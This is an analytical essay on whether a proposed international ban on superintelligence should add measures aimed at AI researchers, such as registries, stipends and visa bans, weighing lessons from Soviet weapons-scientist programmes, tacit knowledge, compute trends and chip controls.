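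Visa bans create a similar conflict. Article XII of the earlier draft lists them among the measures that states should normally try before sabotage or military force against a country developing superintelligence. A general visa ban would keep out that programme's engineers, including any who wanted to defect, so it would need an exception for researchers who ask for protection.

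## Whether the argument from weapons scientists to AI researchers holds

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent without explaining why a programme for Soviet physicists should suit AI researchers. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The dangerous capability rests on a limited number of people.
2. Without help, some of them would work for a forbidden project.
3. Sponsors can find these people and reach them.
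4. The substitute work does not preserve the forbidden skill.
5. The problem shrinks as the group ages.

If all five are true, a government that bans advanced AI should provide for the researchers as well as monitor the chips, and the cost should fall over time. If the capability does not depend on a limited number of people, or sponsors cannot reach them, measures aimed at individuals will not work. If nobody would work for a forbidden project, the measures are unnecessary. If the substitute work preserves the researchers' skills, or the group keeps growing, the measures might still work, but governments would have to maintain them throughout the ban.

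### Skill that dies with its holders

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known argument that a dangerous capability can depend on people. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they claimed that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons.

They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send. Riding a bicycle takes tacit knowledge, since most people who can ride could not write instructions that would teach someone else. Explicit knowledge that has spread widely will survive anything short of social collapse. Tacit knowledge can disappear, because skills decay without practice and pass mainly from person to person. People would have to rediscover a lost skill, which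 might be no easier than the original discovery.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and from weapons designers. In 1942 the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory called for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists and their assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because practical tasks were harder than the physicists had expected, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, but it took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the designers insisted that computer models did not replace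 human judgement.

MacKenzie concedes that the designers had a motive to stress judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. The time a country took to build a bomb included producing the nuclear material, so it does not measure only the difficulty of design. He gives three reasons not to overstate how much losing design skills would protect the world. People would still know that building a bomb was possible, they would still learn some of the relevant skills from civilian nuclear power, and someone might find a cruder way to build one.

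The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that these programmes depend on hands-on skill and on organisations that let specialists work together and learn from one another, so secrecy and poor management can defeat even a well-funded effort. If she is right, a government that hires one emigrant gets much less than the emigrant's old team could have given it.

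### How much AI skill is tacit

AI research depends less on tacit knowledge than weapons design does. Researchers can describe a new training method completely in equations and code, and anyone with suitable chips can run the code. Trial and error is also faster, since someone with a few chips can try an idea in an afternoon, while bomb designers relied on rare and expensive tests. The main exception is judgement about very large training runs, which Luan thought newcomers needed to learn from a few experienced colleagues.

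Much of the progress in AI has come from work on a far smaller scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total operations its experiments took and the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, or under a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

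All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s, the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters, could do that much arithmetic in about 42 minutes at half speed. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware to test. One, a method of spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

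These estimates probably understate the computation involved. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, which leaves out failed attempts and later checks at larger scale. He also had to leave out companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they do not publish their methods. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more efficiently.

The computing requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and a hidden cluster of sixteen chips would need two years to perform that many operations. Scher adds that several of the most important innovations have different benefits at large scale, which a small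 cluster would not reveal.

The claim that the capability rests on few people is therefore true of only some of the work. Building the next frontier model probably depends on a few hundred people. Reducing the computation needed for training, which would gradually undermine the limits on computation, depends on a much larger group, some of whom need very little equipment. A programme for core researchers alone would leave that group out.

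A long ban would erode the skill of running very large training projects, since nobody could lawfully practise it. But MacKenzie's three reasons for caution apply at least as strongly to AI. Everyone knows that capable models are possible, lawful AI work would teach many of the relevant skills, and researchers might find a route to superintelligence that needs far fewer chips. Models already trained would also still exist and may be able to help with the research.

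### What automation changes

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models, supervised by people, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the company was assessing its own product. The figure also does not show whether the 26% included the decisions that matter most. The rise over six months is more informative than the 26% itself.

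In Scher's analysis, a secret project no longer needs human experts once AI systems can do most of the research, though it still needs computing power. The capability would then depend on chips and copies of a model's parameters, and a sponsor would have no scientists to pay. MacKenzie noticed a milder version of this in weapons design, where the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as machines take over parts of a skill. An AI system that could manage a large training run by itself would put the experience of a few hundred people into a file that anyone could copy.

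Automating AI research makes a ban harder to check because AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring them raises fewer moral and legal objections. Scher suggests screening what people ask models to do, or allowing chips to run only approved models. He also considers keeping new models poor at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. But running a model takes few chips, so screening would give strong assurance only if officials monitored nearly every cluster.

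The effect of automation therefore depends on when the ban begins. The draft agreement lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a government waited until models could do most AI research, it would have to control their everyday use as well as their training, which the draft's commentary calls more invasive. With automation at 26% and under human supervision, people still matter, so the case for measures aimed at them was reasonable in late 2026. That case could weaken within a few years, before a programme on the scale of the ISTC was fully under way.

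### Who would work for a forbidden project

In 1992 the fear was that poverty would drive weapons scientists to sell their skills abroad. A decade later, a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would still consider a job in a "rogue" state, but few seem to have gone. Carrigan wrote in *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) that the mass exodus the sponsors feared never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were building nuclear programmes and presumably needed experts. She thought the redirection programmes had made slow progress, so they may not deserve much of the credit.

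Her explanation is that states with successful nuclear programmes staff them almost entirely with their own citizens. This pattern is easier to see in overt recruitment than in secret contracts, and the allegation that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives became public four years after her article. A weaker version of the premise still holds, in which a handful of people might help a forbidden programme and one of them could be enough to teach the rest of a team.

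Few leading AI researchers would be poor after a ban, so those who broke it would have other motives. Some might want the money a rich government could offer. Others would want a large computing cluster and the chance to finish their work. Still others would act out of conviction, believing that superintelligence would cure diseases, that the ban was unjust or that their own country must not fall behind. Stipends work best on people who need the money, and would do little to deter researchers driven by ambition and almost nothing to deter those driven by conviction.

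Researchers' convictions can also lead them to support a ban. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Scher and colleagues point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed to limit experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) and to prohibit some especially dangerous ones. But the biologists gave up much less than AI researchers would, because they could continue most of their work under safety guidelines.

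Scher's guess that prohibition would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level depends on similar considerations. He expects investors to withdraw, and people and companies to obey the law for several reasons, including the consequences of getting caught. He supports this with research on deterrence but not with evidence from any past research ban, and he warns that the figure depends on how credible enforcement is.

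The guess is most plausible for companies, which need investors, customers, chips and hundreds of staff and could not hide all of them. It is much less plausible for a secret state project, whose staff would have their government's protection. The guess is also about total effort, so 5% could mean that one researcher in twenty carries on full time or that everyone carries on for two hours a week. A full-time post might keep the first kind of researcher busy, but it would do little to stop people working two hours a week.

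If penalties did remove 90% or more of the effort going into banned research, most of those who continued would be people undeterred by the threat of prison or of losing a lawful career. A stipend is unlikely to persuade them to stop. It would have more effect on people who broke the ban because they could not find other work, who most resemble the Soviet scientists. There may be few of them, since most displaced practitioners have skills that other employers want.

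Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That would deter many people, but it could also give anyone who had already committed the crime a strong reason to stay under the protection of a government outside the ban.

### Finding and reaching them

Foreign sponsors may have reached about half of the senior former Soviet weapons scientists, and none at the four military biological institutes that never sent the ISTC a proposal. Core AI researchers would be easier to identify because AI companies publish long lists of contributors, but a foreign sponsor would have no access to those working on a rival government's secret project.

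Carrigan raises a more basic objection, that the sponsors of redirection were watching the wrong people. States that built nuclear weapons usually sent their own scientists abroad to train, often as part of a civilian energy programme, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. Western governments paid senior Russian scientists to stay in Russia but did little to monitor who was coming there to train. By 2003, Russian reactor sites had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers.

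A government outside an AI ban could do the same by sending students to study lawful machine learning, having them work for a few years on drug discovery or robotics, and then calling them home. A registry of people who had done restricted research would include none of them. For nuclear expertise, Carrigan proposed that governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency more about who was going where to train. An AI version would require reports on students who had done nothing unlawful, and they would far outnumber nuclear trainees.

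The nuclear pattern may not fully apply to AI. Weapons programmes have security reasons to avoid foreigners, whereas AI companies recruit worldwide and their staff change employers often. A wealthy government could hire a whole team through an ordinary-looking company. Keeping core researchers from leaving would still be useful, but it would only delay a determined government. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. This suggests that other countries already have many of the people they would need.

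### Work that keeps the skill alive

In the programme for former Soviet weapons scientists, substitute work did not let the forbidden skill fade, although the argument requires it to. The ISTC paid for a test stand in Sarov to study implosions, and the expert who allegedly helped Iran said he was making industrial diamonds with explosives. The sponsors could tolerate this because they wanted the skill to stay in Russia and were not trying to end weapons work there. The sponsors of an AI ban would want nobody to use the skill anywhere, including at home, so preserving it would be a bigger problem for them.

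Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lasting disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, including the erosion of tacit knowledge. Most of the work that would be easiest to offer AI researchers would fail this standard. Application-specific AI would be a legal industry that keeps much of the relevant skill in practice, as civilian nuclear power does for weapons.

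The best reply is that the ban's supporters need some of the skill to survive, because alignment research and inspections both require people who understand how training works. Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, and such a project would need experienced staff. On this view the premise is false, but the argument holds without it as long as monitoring keeps skilled people away from large clusters.

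That reply depends entirely on the monitoring. According to the draft's commentary, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned all AI chips and the factories that make them. If the chips and the researchers were both still available, a government that abandoned the ban could restart much faster. Keeping researchers' skills in practice is therefore safest where chip controls are strongest, and the ban's sponsors could not make up for weak controls by paying researchers to do similar lawful work.

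### A group that renews itself

The ISTC's founders expected their problem to shrink. If nobody joins a group of 50,000 people and 5% leave each year through retirement, death or a change of career, about 18,000 remain after 20 years (50,000 × 0.95²⁰). If a group of 70,000 loses people at the same rate but gains 10,000 a year, it grows quickly at first and then levels off at 200,000, where the 5% who leave equal the 10,000 who join.

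| Years | Closed group | Group with 10,000 entrants a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 122,000 |
| 20 | 18,000 | 153,000 |
| 50 | 3,800 | 190,000 |

The numbers are hypothetical, but the difference does not depend much on the rate of loss. If 10% left each year, the open group would still grow to about 96,000 in 20 years. At a 5% rate of loss, a government would have to hold recruitment to 3,500 a year to keep a group of 70,000 from growing. With no recruitment, about 25,000 of them would remain after 20 years.

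MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that tacit knowledge of weapons design might vanish after a break of perhaps two generations. The closed group, which nobody joins, still has 3,800 people after 50 years. The Soviet group did not stay closed, because the weapons institutes hired younger scientists, and the American programmes then paid some of them.

Under an AI ban, people with experience of the largest training runs would form a closed group, because nobody could lawfully gain that experience after the ban. If 150 people could lead such runs, the upper limit of Luan's guess, about 54 would remain after 20 years at a loss of 5% a year. People with general machine learning skills would form an open group, since universities would keep teaching those skills and employers would keep hiring. A redirection programme could reasonably expect to finish its work with the first group, but it would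 face more potential recruits in the second every year.

An indefinite ban that relied on limiting expertise would therefore have to restrict teaching. Article VIII bans teaching prohibited research. That would stop a professor from passing on a banned training method, but not from teaching students how models learn, the background they would need to invent a new one. To make the open group shrink, states would have to restrict ordinary machine learning courses or limit the number of students. Either would damage the medical and scientific uses of AI that the draft encourages. Otherwise, states would have to let the group grow and rely on controlling chips.

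### Powers without an end date

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have no end date. Member states would hold a review conference every three years, but amendments would need consensus in the Executive Council. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China, so either could block a relaxation. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues argue for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough.

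Limits on chips could last for decades without changing most people's lives, but officials with powers over a profession would interview researchers, follow their careers and decide which subjects they could teach and publish. A generation of researchers would enter the field having known no other rules. Researchers would also find it harder to challenge these powers, because the people best able to judge whether the danger had passed would need official permission to do some of the research that could show it. Any official whose job depended on the ban would have little reason to act quickly.

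Scher and colleagues accept that states could misuse central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes, but argue that the present course is much more dangerous. They warn that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with few ways to stop them from keeping that power permanently. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that joint international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency would limit abuse.

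The reply is strong against someone who agrees that superintelligence is near but prefers no ban at all. It does not show that the ban needs powers over researchers, because a ban without them would also prevent a company from building superintelligence if the chip controls worked. American surveillance is evidence that governments can acquire such powers, but not that the powers are harmless. Joint control would also offer little protection to a researcher whom both governments found troublesome. One way to reduce the danger would be to add a rule to the draft that the measures aimed at individuals lapse every three years unless the review conference renews them, while the limits on chips continue.

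### The case for controlling chips alone

A rival view holds that governments could control chips, punish violations and otherwise leave researchers alone, because AI progress depends heavily on computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that AI breakthroughs have come more often from using more computation with simple methods than from building human knowledge into systems. It adds that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments. If training and research both depend on chips, controlling chips slows both. Chips are also easier to find than ideas. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

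Barnett's findings are the main evidence against the rival view. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and would probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. Scher and colleagues also believe that chip controls and research restrictions are both necessary. But the rival view includes penalties, which are a legal restriction, so the disagreement is about how much research would continue despite them.

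The number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If research continued at a fraction *v* of its present speed, the number would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰ᵛ in ten years. If speed is proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% would cut speed to 10%. But Luan thought people on large teams interfere with each other, which suggests the remaining researchers would achieve more than a proportional share. The last column therefore assumes speed is proportional to the square root of effort, so 10% of the effort keeps about 32% of the speed.

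| Research effort that continues | Fall in ten years if speed is proportional to effort | Fall in ten years if speed follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59,000-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 10% | 3-fold | 32-fold |
| 1% | 1.1-fold | 3-fold |

If research were unrestricted, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take sixteen H100s less than 20 minutes after a decade, and chip controls would be useless. If Scher's guess of 1–10% is right, penalties alone would remove most of the problem. In three of the four cases with reduced effort, the number of operations needed would fall at most ninefold in 20 years and would still be above the level at which the draft requires inspectors to approve a training run. In the remaining case it would fall about a thousandfold, and sixteen H100s could complete the training in about 17 hours.

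The choice between the rival view and the full set of measures therefore depends on facts that nobody has measured, mainly how much research effort would continue despite penalties and how much a small, scattered group could achieve. Interviews, registries and stipends would help most if about a tenth of the effort continued and the remaining researchers were unusually productive. If AI systems did the research, progress would no longer depend on how many people were willing to break the law, and measures aimed at people would add little. Chip controls would then matter more, though they would have to cover smaller clusters.

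Supporters of the rival view could also tighten the chip controls. The draft's commentary mentions lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s to eight, halting chip production, and destroying existing chips. These options would burden businesses and users more than the draft's controls but would spare researchers from monitoring. Lower limits are harder to enforce, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find.

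Chip controls are weakest against an approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think such an approach might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Officials could not find those researchers by counting chips. A registry would help only if it already listed people working on an idea that few others considered dangerous, and a stipend would help only if they had applied for one.
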